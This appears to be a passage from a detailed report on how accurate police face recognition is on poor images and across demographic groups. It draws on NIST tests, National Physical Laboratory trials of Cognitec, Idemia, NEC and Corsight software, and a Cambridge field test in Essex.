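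Researchers working on general image recognition met the same problem earlier. ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019, applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. It made robustness easy to compare, and many later papers relied on it or on similar sets. But in a 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues, methods that did well on artificial corruptions failed on camera traps. A gain on artificial damage is therefore a reason to try a product on real footage, but it gives little indication of how large the gain will be there.

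### Image-quality scores

A system can avoid some errors by refusing images that are too poor to search. Quality-assessment software gives each image a score that should predict whether it will match a good portrait of the same person. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* distinguishes this single score from a list of specific defects, such as poor focus or a turned head. The list is more useful at a passport office, where a photographer can correct the defect and retake the photo.

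NIST tests image quality scores by discarding the lowest-scoring images and counting the misses that remain. In one test, it sets the threshold so that 15 accurate recognition algorithms miss 1% of true pairs. If 10,000 photographs produce 100 misses, a perfect quality score would be lowest for those 100 photographs, and discarding them would bring the miss rate to zero. With actual scores, some misses remain because some unmatchable photographs score highly. The scores work best for identifying the very worst images and less well for identifying the worst 5%.

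In 2021, some developers' quality scores predicted misses by their own recognition software but not by other companies'. A police force that buys quality-scoring and recognition software separately should therefore check that they work together. Quality scores can also be accurate for only some kinds of damage. In *Effect of Lossy Compression Algorithms on Face Image Quality and Recognition*, Schlett, Schachner and colleagues (2023) found that modern scores tracked the harm from compression well. But a face in sunglasses can look like a high-quality image to a person, even though the glasses harm recognition as much as obvious blur does.

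Stricter settings reject more good images along with the bad ones. In an example from Grother and colleagues' 2021 slides, a very lenient setting accepts 60 unmatchable photographs in 10,000 and rejects one that would have matched. A stricter setting accepts only 10 unmatchable photographs but rejects 100 good ones. The stricter setting may be worthwhile for a passport photograph that will stay on file for ten years, but a still from a shop robbery can't be retaken, so rejecting it ends the search.

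If a watchlist camera rejects every frame of a wanted person, a tester has to count that as a miss. Otherwise a strict quality setting would make the system look more accurate than it is, as it did at the border gate that rejected bad pictures.

Bhatta and colleagues suggest that each user set the limit by experiment, degrading known photographs in steps and searching for them with the same software and a similar gallery. The limit should be stricter than the one read from the curve, because real masks and everyday photographs turned out to be much worse. It can be more lenient for searches without a threshold, which still work with poorer probes.

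### Sharpening and upscaling

A recognition system can use restoration software on a poor image instead of refusing it, but the software can't recover detail that the image no longer contains. If a photograph is shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, each new pixel is roughly the average of 100 old ones. Many sets of 100 pixels have the same average, so many different sharp faces would shrink to the same small picture. Ordinary enlargement spreads the averages over a larger area and leaves the face soft or blocky.

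A generative network instead produces one of the many sharp faces that fit the small picture, usually one that resembles the faces in its training data. Details such as the edge of an eyelid or the shape of a nostril are guesses based on other people's faces. These guesses may help if the person's face is typical. If it isn't, the result is a convincing picture of somebody who doesn't exist, and it may look more like a stranger in the gallery than like the person on camera.

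Cuellar and colleagues' experiment includes a small measurement of this effect. They turned heads by having a network encode each face and redraw it. Even with the turn set to zero, the redrawn faces differed slightly from the originals and gave different error rates, so the researchers had to shift the whole curve for head angle to make it comparable with the others. The network has to generate much more missing detail for a blurred photograph of a real person than for their starting images, which were sharp and came from a similar network.

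Removing noise is safer than adding detail. Compression may have helped in the 2026 experiment because it removed noise. Police have also altered images by hand. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case in which an officer copied facial features from high-resolution pictures, pasted them onto a poor photograph of a suspect and used the result to search a database.

A fair test of restoration runs every search twice at the same threshold, once with the degraded image and once with the restored one. It must also include searches for people who are not in the gallery. If the added detail makes faces look more typical, hits and false alerts could rise together, and a test limited to people in the gallery would show only the rise in hits, making restoration look like an improvement.

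## Evidence on differences between demographic groups

A low average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a watchlist camera is accurate for most passers-by but often confuses women of one ethnicity with each other, those women will face most of the wrongful stops. Researchers call this difference in error rates a demographic differential. Most measurements of it come from good photographs, but the confirmed American cases of wrongful accusation after a face search arose in investigations, where images are often poor. Most of those cases involved Black people, according to Cuellar and colleagues.

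*Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strongly influenced public debate on the subject. It found that commercial software often misclassified the sex of Black women. The study tested classification, in which software assigns one face to a category, though many people cited it as evidence about face recognition, in which software compares two faces. Recognition errors can have other causes. NIST then set out to measure whether recognition software had similar problems.

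### NIST's 2019 study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three collections were mostly good portraits. Border officers had less time and less control over the setting, and their pictures included turned or cropped faces, low contrast and poor resolution. The study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet.

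The mugshot records listed each person's race, but the other collections listed only country of birth. The researchers therefore chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable substitute for race.

They applied one threshold to everyone, as most working systems do. Many academic studies instead compare groups' miss rates at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false matches.

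The false match rate also depends on how testers pair people. If they pair strangers at random, most pairs differ in sex, age or ethnicity, which makes them easy for software to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. A vendor's rate of one in a million for random pairs could therefore be one in 10,000 for two people of the same age, sex and race.

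In NIST's results, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

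The table gives mugshot results for one algorithm, Imperial-002. Its threshold produced a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 over pairs of the same sex and race.

| Group | True pairs missed | False matches per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 1.70% | about 500 |
| American Indian men | 1.21% | about 250 |
| Asian women | 1.43% | about 40 |
| Asian men | 0.51% | about 16 |
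| Black women | 0.36% | about 25 |
| Black men | 0.21% | 10 or fewer |
| White women | 0.77% | 10 or fewer |
| White men | 0.62% | 10 or fewer |

This algorithm missed true matches less often for Black women than for White women, but it made false matches more often. It was therefore "less accurate" for Black women only in its rate of false matches.

### From pairs to searches

One-to-one results matter for watchlists because most search algorithms compare the probe with each gallery image separately. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, a significant minority do not, and testers can measure demographic differences in those algorithms' results only by running searches.

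Grother and colleagues ran three sets of searches on mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. Each gallery combined two groups of equal size, such as 800,000 White men and 800,000 White women. Most algorithms missed Black men slightly less often than White men, and women more often than men. For many algorithms, the false alert rate for Black women was about ten times that for Black men.

A few developers, including Idemia, NEC, Toshiba, Aware, Tevian and Real Networks, supplied algorithms with no detectable group difference in false alerts. These algorithms' false alert rates also stayed about the same as the gallery grew. A search algorithm can use the gallery to correct its scores, which a one-to-one system cannot do. NEC's algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested, so false alert rates can be equal across groups without a loss of accuracy. However, these searches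 used only mugshots, so they do not show whether the rates would stay equal on street images.

Without a threshold, every search returns the same number of candidates, so groups cannot differ in how often they produce a false alert. Differences in scores can still affect the result. Grother and colleagues suggest that when the search is for a Black woman, other people's photographs sometimes score high enough to outrank the right one. If the software displays scores, an examiner will also see higher scores beside the wrong candidates in these searches and may come to trust those candidates more.

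### Why the two errors have different causes

Good photography does not prevent false matches, because two strangers can look alike even in perfect photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a group's absence from an algorithm's training images as one possible cause. The results for algorithms developed in China fit that explanation, although Grother and colleagues did not examine any developer's training images.

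Misses depend much more on the camera. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Either problem makes a new picture less like the person's reference photograph.

In NIST's tests, Black people had the lowest miss rates among the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest among the border photographs. American mugshot standards have explicitly covered the lighting of dark and light skin since the 1990s. Border cameras stand at a fixed height, and Grother and colleagues suggest that bright ceiling lights behind tall travellers may leave their faces too dark.

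This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two collections show different people and the time between photographs may also differ. Grother and colleagues did not test what caused the reversal. The differences were small with the best algorithms, which missed under 1% of travellers from almost every country. One of these algorithms, from VisionLabs, did worst on Liberian and Somali women under 45, but still missed fewer than 1.4% of them.

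Images from street cameras resemble those from border cameras more than they resemble police studio mugshots. A group with the fewest misses in a mugshot test could therefore have the most with street cameras.

### Reducing many groups to one number

Comparing products is hard when each has a separate error rate for dozens of groups. In 2022, NIST published a report on ways to summarise differences between groups, and its web page now lists several summary measures for each one-to-one algorithm. For false matches, NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex. The table shows four of the measures, calculated from Imperial-002's miss rates for the eight mugshot groups.

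| Measure | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 8.1 | The six groups in between |
| Worst rate ÷ ordinary average | 2.0 | Part of the gap, because the worst group raises the average |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 2.4 | How far the result depends on a group with very few errors |
| Typical distance from the geometric mean | A factor of 1.8 | Whether the unusual groups have more errors or fewer |

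The worst group's miss rate could be both twice the average and eight times another group's, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully cite very different figures. Measures that divide by the best rate or the geometric mean also can't be calculated if any group has no errors, because the divisor is then zero. This happens easily in small tests. NIST also uses the Gini coefficient, which shows how unequal the rates are but not which groups do badly.

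None of these ratios shows how common the errors are, since miss rates of 0.2% and 1.6% have the same ratio as 5% and 40%. Ratios between named groups, such as women and men, at least show which group has the higher error rate. But NIST averages them over ages and regions, so a high rate for older women from one region may not show up.

The two sets of results also come from different kinds of images. NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits, and misses by comparing medium-quality airport photographs with portraits. Neither set includes surveillance images.

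### The test of the Police National Database software

The National Physical Laboratory also broke down its Cognitec results for the 401 volunteers by demographic group. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three searches, so results could hardly differ between groups. Results did differ between groups when the laboratory applied a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false alert rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White people of both sexes. It was 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men, although that difference could be due to chance. An average for all women (3.8%) or all Black people (5.5%) would have hidden how much worse the software was for Black women.

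The rate for Black women is about 250 times the rate for White people, but that multiple is unreliable. The rate for White people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the false alerts come from one person. The rate for Black women, based on 60 women, has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, and even 5% is far above the rate for White people.

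The age results seem to conflict with NIST's. The false alert rate was 0.1% for volunteers aged 42 or over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29, whereas NIST found more false matches among elderly people. The mix of ages in the gallery probably explains much of the difference. Only about a quarter of its photographs showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer people of their own age to be confused with, while NIST compared people of similar ages.

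A gallery's mix of sexes can change which sex has more false matches. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) gives results for searches in balanced galleries and in galleries where one sex made up 75% or 90% of the people. False matches between a woman and a man were about a tenth as common as those within one sex. Women had more false matches than men when the gallery was balanced. The gap widened when the gallery was mostly female, and men had more false matches when it was mostly male.

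The British test used equal numbers of images from six groups, so Black women made up a sixth of the gallery. They accounted for about 1% of arrests in the England and Wales figures the laboratory used. In a police database of the same size with a mix similar to those arrests, the false alert rate for Black women would probably be lower than the 9.9% in the test, and the rate for White men would probably be higher than in the test.

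### Who is wrongly put forward

In a retrospective search, a false match mainly affects the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore also counted how many people in each group had their photographs wrongly returned. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly ranked first.

The laboratory then reweighted the probes to match arrest figures, and Black women's share of the people wrongly ranked first fell to 9%. It concluded that whom police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. But 9% is still about nine times Black women's share of the probes, while White men made up 69% of the probes and only 29% of the people wrongly ranked first. The gallery still held equal numbers from each group, so a real database would give different shares.

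All these results come from clear pictures, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The photographers retook smartphone pictures that were blurred or showed the person with closed eyes. Some photographs had uneven light or showed people in sunglasses, but none resembled a small, blurred still from a shop camera.

### The same photographs with different software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software intended for the Home Office's Strategic Facial Matching service. On the same photographs, the software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a different person was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores therefore gave no misses and no false alerts for any group.

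Differences appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. The table compares the two products at settings with similar overall error rates. The false alert columns use thresholds of 0.80 for Cognitec and 2,212 for Idemia, and the hit rate columns use 0.90 and 8,640.

| Group | False alerts, Cognitec | False alerts, Idemia | Hits, Cognitec | Hits, Idemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
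| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

Idemia made fewer errors overall than Cognitec, and its false alerts were also spread much more evenly across groups. The remaining differences at that threshold were not statistically significant. Cognitec missed Black men more often than Black women, though this may be chance, while Idemia missed Black women more often than Black men. Both systems were tested on the same photographs, so a force that changes its software cannot assume that the old group results still hold.

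The perfect result also has limits. The laboratory identified the error-free range after seeing the scores, and a new set of photographs might contain a stranger who scores above 3,051 or a true match below 3,981. The groups were also small. The 60 Black women provided roughly 590 searches for people not in the gallery. By the 3/n rule, zero false alerts in 590 independent searches is compatible with a false alert rate of up to 0.5%. A cautious tester who counted women instead of searches would put the upper bound at 5%.

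Poor images are the larger uncertainty, because the test cannot show which groups the software would start to miss first.

### Group differences in poor images

In theory, poor images can widen the difference between groups by one measure and narrow it by another. Suppose two groups' true-match scores are normally distributed with means of 6 and 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.72. Blur then lowers every true-match score by 2.

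| Images | Misses, group averaging 6 | Misses, group averaging 5.5 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.1% | 3.8% | 2.6 points | 3.3 |
| Blurred | 39% | 59% | 20 points | 1.5 |

In this example, blur lowered both groups' scores equally, but the gap in misses between the groups grew almost eightfold, while the ratio of their misses fell by more than half. If blur also lowers strangers' scores, fewer strangers reach the threshold in any group, so the gap in false matches narrows.

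Cuellar and colleagues degraded computer-generated faces and found that false positives were generally most common for Black people, especially Black women, and least common for White men. These differences shrank as the images got worse, but differences in misses grew, with more misses for Black and Asian women.

These results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. The experiment used one open-source algorithm, and other software assigned the generated faces to racial groups. About 5% of the usable faces were Black. The gallery roughly matched US demographics, so only about ten of the 167 faces in it at any one time were Black women.

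Bhatta and colleagues used real mugshots and found that sex mattered more than race. For each group, they measured how far the scores for the right person lay from the highest scores for strangers, in units of the scores' typical spread. When ArcFace compared clear photographs, the distance was 9.98 for African-American men, 8.50 for White men, 7.28 for White women and 6.93 for African-American women. When the distance is shorter, it takes less blur for a stranger to outscore the right person.

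Part of the difference came from unequal numbers of people and photographs. When the researchers used 2,797 people from each group, with one gallery photograph per person, White women scored 6.84 and African-American women 6.82, but the gap between men and women remained. As the probes became blurred or small, women of both groups had many more wrong first-place matches than men, and the racial gap within each sex was much smaller.

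This result is compatible with the large racial differences in false alerts that NIST and the British laboratory measured. An error in Bhatta and colleagues' experiment depends on the gap between two scores, whereas a false alert depends on whether a stranger's score passes a fixed value. Poor images could therefore cause errors in investigators' candidate lists that differ mainly by sex, even if the same software's false alerts differ mainly by race.

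Training face recognition software on low-resolution images may not reduce differences between demographic groups. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) found that it did not. Their software recognised the Caucasian group most reliably and the African group least reliably in every setting. The settings with the best average accuracy did not spread errors more evenly across groups, and the size of the imbalance depended on the resolution of the test images.

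The reference photographs may also be poor, for example when investigators compare one security-camera still with another. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer reported lower accuracy and larger demographic differences in such searches (CVF's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision*, 2026). Most experiments blur only the probe, so they may understate demographic differences in these investigations.

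None of these experiments measured both misses and false alerts for a current commercial product on real surveillance images. Trials in which volunteers walk past live cameras come closer, but they usually include few people from each demographic group.

### Can thresholds and better algorithms remove the difference?

Supporters of face recognition can cite results that show no measurable bias. At a threshold of 0.90, even Cognitec's software gave no false alerts for any group. King (2023), a researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued that the best algorithms should have nearly equal error rates across groups when police use them for investigative leads. When he searched for his own face in a collection of mugshots that did not include him, the closest stranger scored 0.37, while likely matches score above 0.7.

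King attached conditions to his argument, including the size and make-up of the gallery and the number of searches. He also said that police may have to reject poor probe images in searches for minor crimes, to prevent wrongful arrests. He therefore did not go as far as claiming that group differences no longer matter in the field.

A higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches. Grother and colleagues give the example of a system whose owner allows one false match in 5,000 comparisons. The threshold achieves this rate for one group, but another group has one false match in 1,000. Raising the threshold until the second group also has one in 5,000 increases misses in both groups and lowers the first group's false match rate below what the owner asked for.

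In the Cognitec results, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all false alerts, including those for Black women, but it lowered the hit rate much more for Black men (from 98.9% to 83.0%) than for Asian men (from 99.6% to 99.0%). How much this difference matters depends on the use. A missed match does no direct harm to a suspect the police fail to identify, but it would delay a traveller at a border gate.

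A threshold of 0.85 is a compromise. At that setting, the hit rate for Black men was 95.3%, and the false alert rate was 1.2% for Black women, 0.4% for Asian men and zero for the other four groups. Raising the threshold had made false alerts much rarer, but all the remaining ones came from two groups. The laboratory judged the differences at 0.85 too small to test for statistical significance.

With very large galleries, which contain twins and siblings, a threshold strict enough to limit false alerts can make an algorithm miss many more people. In one of NIST's mugshot searches, an algorithm missed half of the people it should have found when the threshold allowed one false alert in 10,000 searches.

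Another proposal is to give each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues reject this for passport checks because impostors could seek out stolen documents from countries with low thresholds. Passers-by show no document to a street camera, so the software would have to guess each person's group from the image. Those guesses would probably be least reliable for the lowest-quality images.

Better algorithms are a more promising way to reduce the differences. Grother and colleagues expect more accurate software to have smaller differentials because it makes fewer errors in total, and Idemia's results fit that expectation. Luevano and colleagues found no such improvement in fairness on low-resolution faces. The two positions are partly about different quantities. If one group's miss rate falls from 10% to 1% and another's from 5% to 0.5%, far fewer people experience an error, but the first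 group's rate is still twice the second's. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the aim is to limit the number of people harmed or to have groups share the risk equally.

Developers have also had more reason to reduce misses than to equalise false matches across groups. Grother and colleagues say that a prime incentive in NIST's tests was to lower the overall miss rate, and that NIST planned to change its reporting to encourage equal false positive rates. Idemia and NEC have largely equalised these rates on mugshots.

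A fixed threshold may not suit street images, and some researchers would do without one. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) proposes judging whether someone is in the gallery by agreement on the top-ranked person instead of by a score. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses other gallery photographs of the top-ranked person for the same purpose. That method also worked on degraded probes, with similar accuracy across demographic groups. It needs several photographs of each person, so it would not help with a watchlist that has only one photograph per person.

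## Trials with volunteers in front of live cameras

Testers can count the people a live police camera misses by putting volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and sending the volunteers past the camera in a real crowd, a method they call "seeding" the crowd. Every volunteer is on the watchlist, so any volunteer the system doesn't flag counts as a miss.

A seeded trial combines the real street of an operational evaluation with the recruited volunteers of a scenario evaluation. If the testers later run the saved video through other software, that is a technology evaluation. The main weakness of a seeded trial is that volunteers follow instructions, while a wanted person who notices a camera van may turn back.

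### The 2022 street video

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on video from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the trial and its first results, which were for NEC's NeoFace software. Most of the roughly 400 volunteers walked past the cameras ten times, and an estimated 132,000 other people passed on the same days.

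Staff scanned the barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the laboratory had a record of the walk and could count a miss even if the software never found the volunteer's face. Relying on the software's own records would have left out such walks and raised the reported hit rate.

The police did not put the volunteers on their live watchlists, because alerts about them would have interrupted the operation. The laboratory later replayed the saved video, using a list of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody photographs to measure hits, and the custody photographs alone to measure false alerts. The laboratory ignored alerts about ordinary pedestrians because nobody knew who they were, but those pedestrians still blocked the cameras' view and gave the software more faces to process.

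Other conditions besides the sunny weather were favourable. Staff told the volunteers to walk normally and said they need not look at the camera, but asked them not to look down at their phones. The volunteers' reference photographs were at most about a day old. However, volunteers could wear sunhats and sunglasses, and the saved video had visible compression damage that live video would not have had.

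### Results for NEC's software

The table gives NEC's results at each threshold. The second row for 0.60 gives the results when the laboratory let the software accept less frontal and less reliable faces in the London video.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alert rate with 178,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% |
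| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% |

The best-known result, an 89% hit rate at a threshold of 0.60, used looser face detection. Loosening the detection raised the hit rate by four points at the same threshold, so the threshold alone does not specify how a police force has set up its system. For a watchlist of 10,000 images, Mansfield estimates a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000. In trials from 2016 to 2019, earlier versions of the software had a hit rate of about 72% and a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images.

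The same volunteers also posed for still photographs, which the software compared with the same reference photographs, so the results show how much harder the street was. In about 4,000 searches with the stills, only 13 true matches scored below 0.653, the highest score for a stranger other than an identical twin. At that threshold, the software would have missed about 0.3% of the stills. On the street, it missed 21% at the slightly lower threshold of 0.64, a miss rate more than sixty times as high.

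Some of those misses came from crowding. When more than 70 people a minute walked towards the cameras, the hit rate was 85%, compared with 91% at quieter times. On the busiest day, the rate was 77% for volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% for taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter ones. Most of the youngest volunteers were police cadets who came that day, so the trial cannot separate the effect of age from the effects of height and crowding.

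Equipment failure also affected the results. In Cardiff, where the temperature reached 33 °C, the cameras malfunctioned and the police replaced them with a single camera that they had no time to adjust properly. Faces in its video were smaller and less frontal, and the hit rate fell significantly. When the laboratory later replayed the video with settings that allowed such faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The published 94% hit rate for Cardiff includes this correction. A police force that discovered the problem after a live deployment could not go back and find the people it had missed.

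### Few false alerts and claims of no bias

At the 0.60 threshold with looser detection, seven volunteers set off false alerts. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were White. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and classed the system as equitable at that setting. The Metropolitan Police then said that the software had no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or above. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton, objected that the sample was too small to support this claim, according to Biometric Update.

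A rough calculation supports the objection. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. With seven people falsely matched, at least five would have to be Black for their over-representation to be statistically significant in a simple one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose Black passers-by were 3.4 times as likely as everyone else to set off a false alert. On average, 58% of the people falsely matched would then be Black, but a test with seven people would detect the difference only about 38% of the time.

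At a lower threshold of 0.56, 33 volunteers set off false alerts and 22 of them were Black, a statistically significant difference. The higher threshold probably made false alerts too rare to measure this difference, rather than eliminating it.

The Metropolitan Police now use a setting of 0.64, at which the test produced no false alerts. Fussey told The Guardian that false matches "were not actually assessed" at this setting. The laboratory did run the video at it, but had no false matches to compare between groups. As in the Idemia test, the upper bound on the false alert rate for Black women is still high, because only 60 took part. For a list of 10,000 images, the bound is about 1 in 3,600 if all their walks were independent, and about 1 in 360 if the tester counts each woman once instead of each walk, which is above the College of Policing's suggested limit.

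For a list of 1,000 images with the same demographic mix as arrests in South Wales, Mansfield estimates that every group's false alert rate would be below 1 in 30,000, even at a threshold of 0.56. At that rate, few people of any group would be wrongly stopped. This is a good argument that the harm is small on a short list, but it does not show that the groups face equal risks.

### The same video with Corsight's software

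Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told a parliamentary committee that the NEC test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update. The laboratory's later test of Corsight Apollo 4 shows how much results can change with the software. The table compares hit rates on the same five days, at thresholds of 0.60 for NEC and 55 for Corsight.

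| Date and place | Estimated crowd | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 24,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 35,000 | 91% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 38,000 | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 28,000 | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 7,000 | 94% | 91% |
| All days | 132,000 | 89% | 89% |

The NEC and Corsight products had the same overall hit rate but did worst on different days. NEC's worst day was the most crowded one, while Corsight's was the first day, when NEC did slightly better than its average. A police force therefore cannot use one product's results to predict which streets will be difficult for another.

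Corsight had a lower false alert rate at a threshold of 55 than NEC had at 0.60. Corsight produced seven false alerts from three people, while NEC produced twelve from seven people. Corsight's hit rate varied by nine percentage points between days, even though the weather was similar each day. The National Physical Laboratory found this variation statistically significant and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups.

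### The Cambridge test

Essex Police use Corsight's software at the same threshold of 55. In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested it with 188 actors, who walked past cameras on marked police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The software correctly identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

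The gap of almost 39 points between the Cambridge hit rate and the laboratory's 89% is too large to be due to chance. If each actor counts as one independent trial, the standard error is about 3.6 points for the Cambridge figure and 0.9 for the laboratory's, so the gap is about ten times the standard error of the difference. The laboratory's longer watchlist doesn't explain the gap either, since adding 180,000 strangers gives the software more chances to rank the wrong person first and should, if anything, lower the hit rate.

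To see what could produce such a gap, it helps to divide a hit into stages. The camera has to capture a usable view of the face, the software has to detect the face, and the comparison has to score above the threshold. The hit rate is the product of the three rates:

hit rate = capture rate × detection rate × matching rate

Each rate covers only the people who passed the previous stage. For example, rates of 95%, 95% and 99% give a hit rate of 89%. Rates of 75%, 75% and 90% give 51%, although none of the three looks disastrous by itself.

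The US Department of Homeland Security's Biometric Technology Rallies count capture failures separately from matching failures. Volunteers pass through several companies' camera systems, and algorithms then try to match the resulting images. If a camera system supplies no usable image of someone, that is a capture failure, and the matching rate excludes it. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises Essex's deployments, reports that Corsight's matching rate in the 2022 rally was 99.8% overall and more than 99.3% for every skin-tone group.

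The rally result is useful for choosing an algorithm, but a police force needs to know the share of wanted people the whole system will find, which is the product of the success rates at every stage. With a 99.8% matching rate, that share would be 89.8% if the cameras captured 90% of wanted people and 49.9% if they captured half. A buyer could easily mistake the 99.8% for the share the whole system will find.

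The rally's matching rate may not apply to street images either. In the laboratory's test, Corsight's hit rate rose from 89.3% at a threshold of 55 to 95.4% at 40. The software cannot match a face it has not detected, so at least 95.4% of the walks must have passed the capture and detection stages. At 55, the software therefore matched between 89.3% and 93.6% of the faces it detected, well below the rally's 99.8%. The software version and threshold may also have differed, so the street images may not explain the whole difference.

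The misses in Cambridge could have come mainly from the cameras and detector, mainly from matching, or from both. If the matching rate was 93.6%, the cameras and detector together missed about 46% of the actors, and Essex would need to move the cameras, improve the light or change the detection settings. If they missed only 4.6%, the most they missed in the laboratory's test, the matching rate was about 53%, and a lower threshold or better reference photographs would help.

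### What could explain the gap

The laboratory's trials measured some possible causes, but none of those measurements used the Chelmsford video.

| Difference between the tests | Relevant evidence | Status as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | NEC's hit rate was 6 points lower at busy times | Tested on the 2022 video, but the effect was too small |
| Face detection settings | Looser settings raised NEC's hit rate by 4 points in the full set of videos | Tested for NEC, conjectured for Corsight |
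| Cameras and light | Corsight's hit rate varied by 9 points between sunny days | Tested only in summer, conjectured for Chelmsford in February |
| Reference photographs | The laboratory used photographs from the same day | Conjectured |
| Hidden or lowered faces | The laboratory asked volunteers not to look down at phones | Conjectured |
| Live processing | The laboratory replayed saved video, whereas the vans processed it live | Conjectured |
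| Software version or settings | The laboratory tested Apollo 4 on its own installation | Conjectured |
| Counting of undetected faces | The laboratory's barcode log included them as misses | Conjectured |

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of the two tests, says that environmental conditions affected accuracy in both. The Cambridge researchers also examined whether covered faces were linked to differences between groups. But neither the summary nor the impact assessment reports the lighting, the camera settings, the age of the actors' reference photographs or the method of counting undetected faces. These details are the most likely to explain the gap.

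Some of the explanations would need a very large effect to account for the lower hit rate on their own. If the software otherwise did as well as in the laboratory's test, about 43% of the actors' walks would have to show no usable face to bring the hit rate down to 50.7%. Different ways of counting undetected faces are also an unlikely cause. The laboratory already counted them as misses, so if the Cambridge researchers had left them out, this would have raised their hit rate, not lowered it.

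A little evidence suggests that low match scores were part of the problem in Essex. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed the video with the same watchlist but lowered the threshold from 55 to 40. Nine people set off alerts instead of five. One of the original five was the false alert, and the extra four looked like people on the watchlist, although officers could not confirm this. If all four were correct matches, the threshold of 55 had missed half of the eight wanted people whom the software could recognise at 40. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lost only about 6% of hits.

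Eight people are far too few for an estimate, and the people on this watchlist had ordinary police photographs instead of new portraits. But the replay is consistent with the Cambridge researchers' suggestion that Essex could lower the threshold. Lowering it would make little difference if the system had failed to detect most of the missed faces at all.

ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) contain sensible advice from the independent committee that advises public services in Essex. It suggested that the force bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. They could, for instance, replay any saved Chelmsford video with the laboratory's settings, then repeat the searches with new reference photographs of the same actors. If the hit rate stayed near 50% throughout, the cameras, the light or the actors' behaviour would be the likely cause.

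### Group results in the three tests

The laboratory ran both tests on the same video, so differences between their group results come from the software and its settings. The table gives hit rates at thresholds of 0.60 for NEC and 55 for Corsight.

| Group | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% | 89% |
| Asian men | 90% | 92% |
| Black women | 83% | 88% |
| Black men | 90% | 94% |
| White women | 89% | 89% |
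| White men | 88% | 86% |

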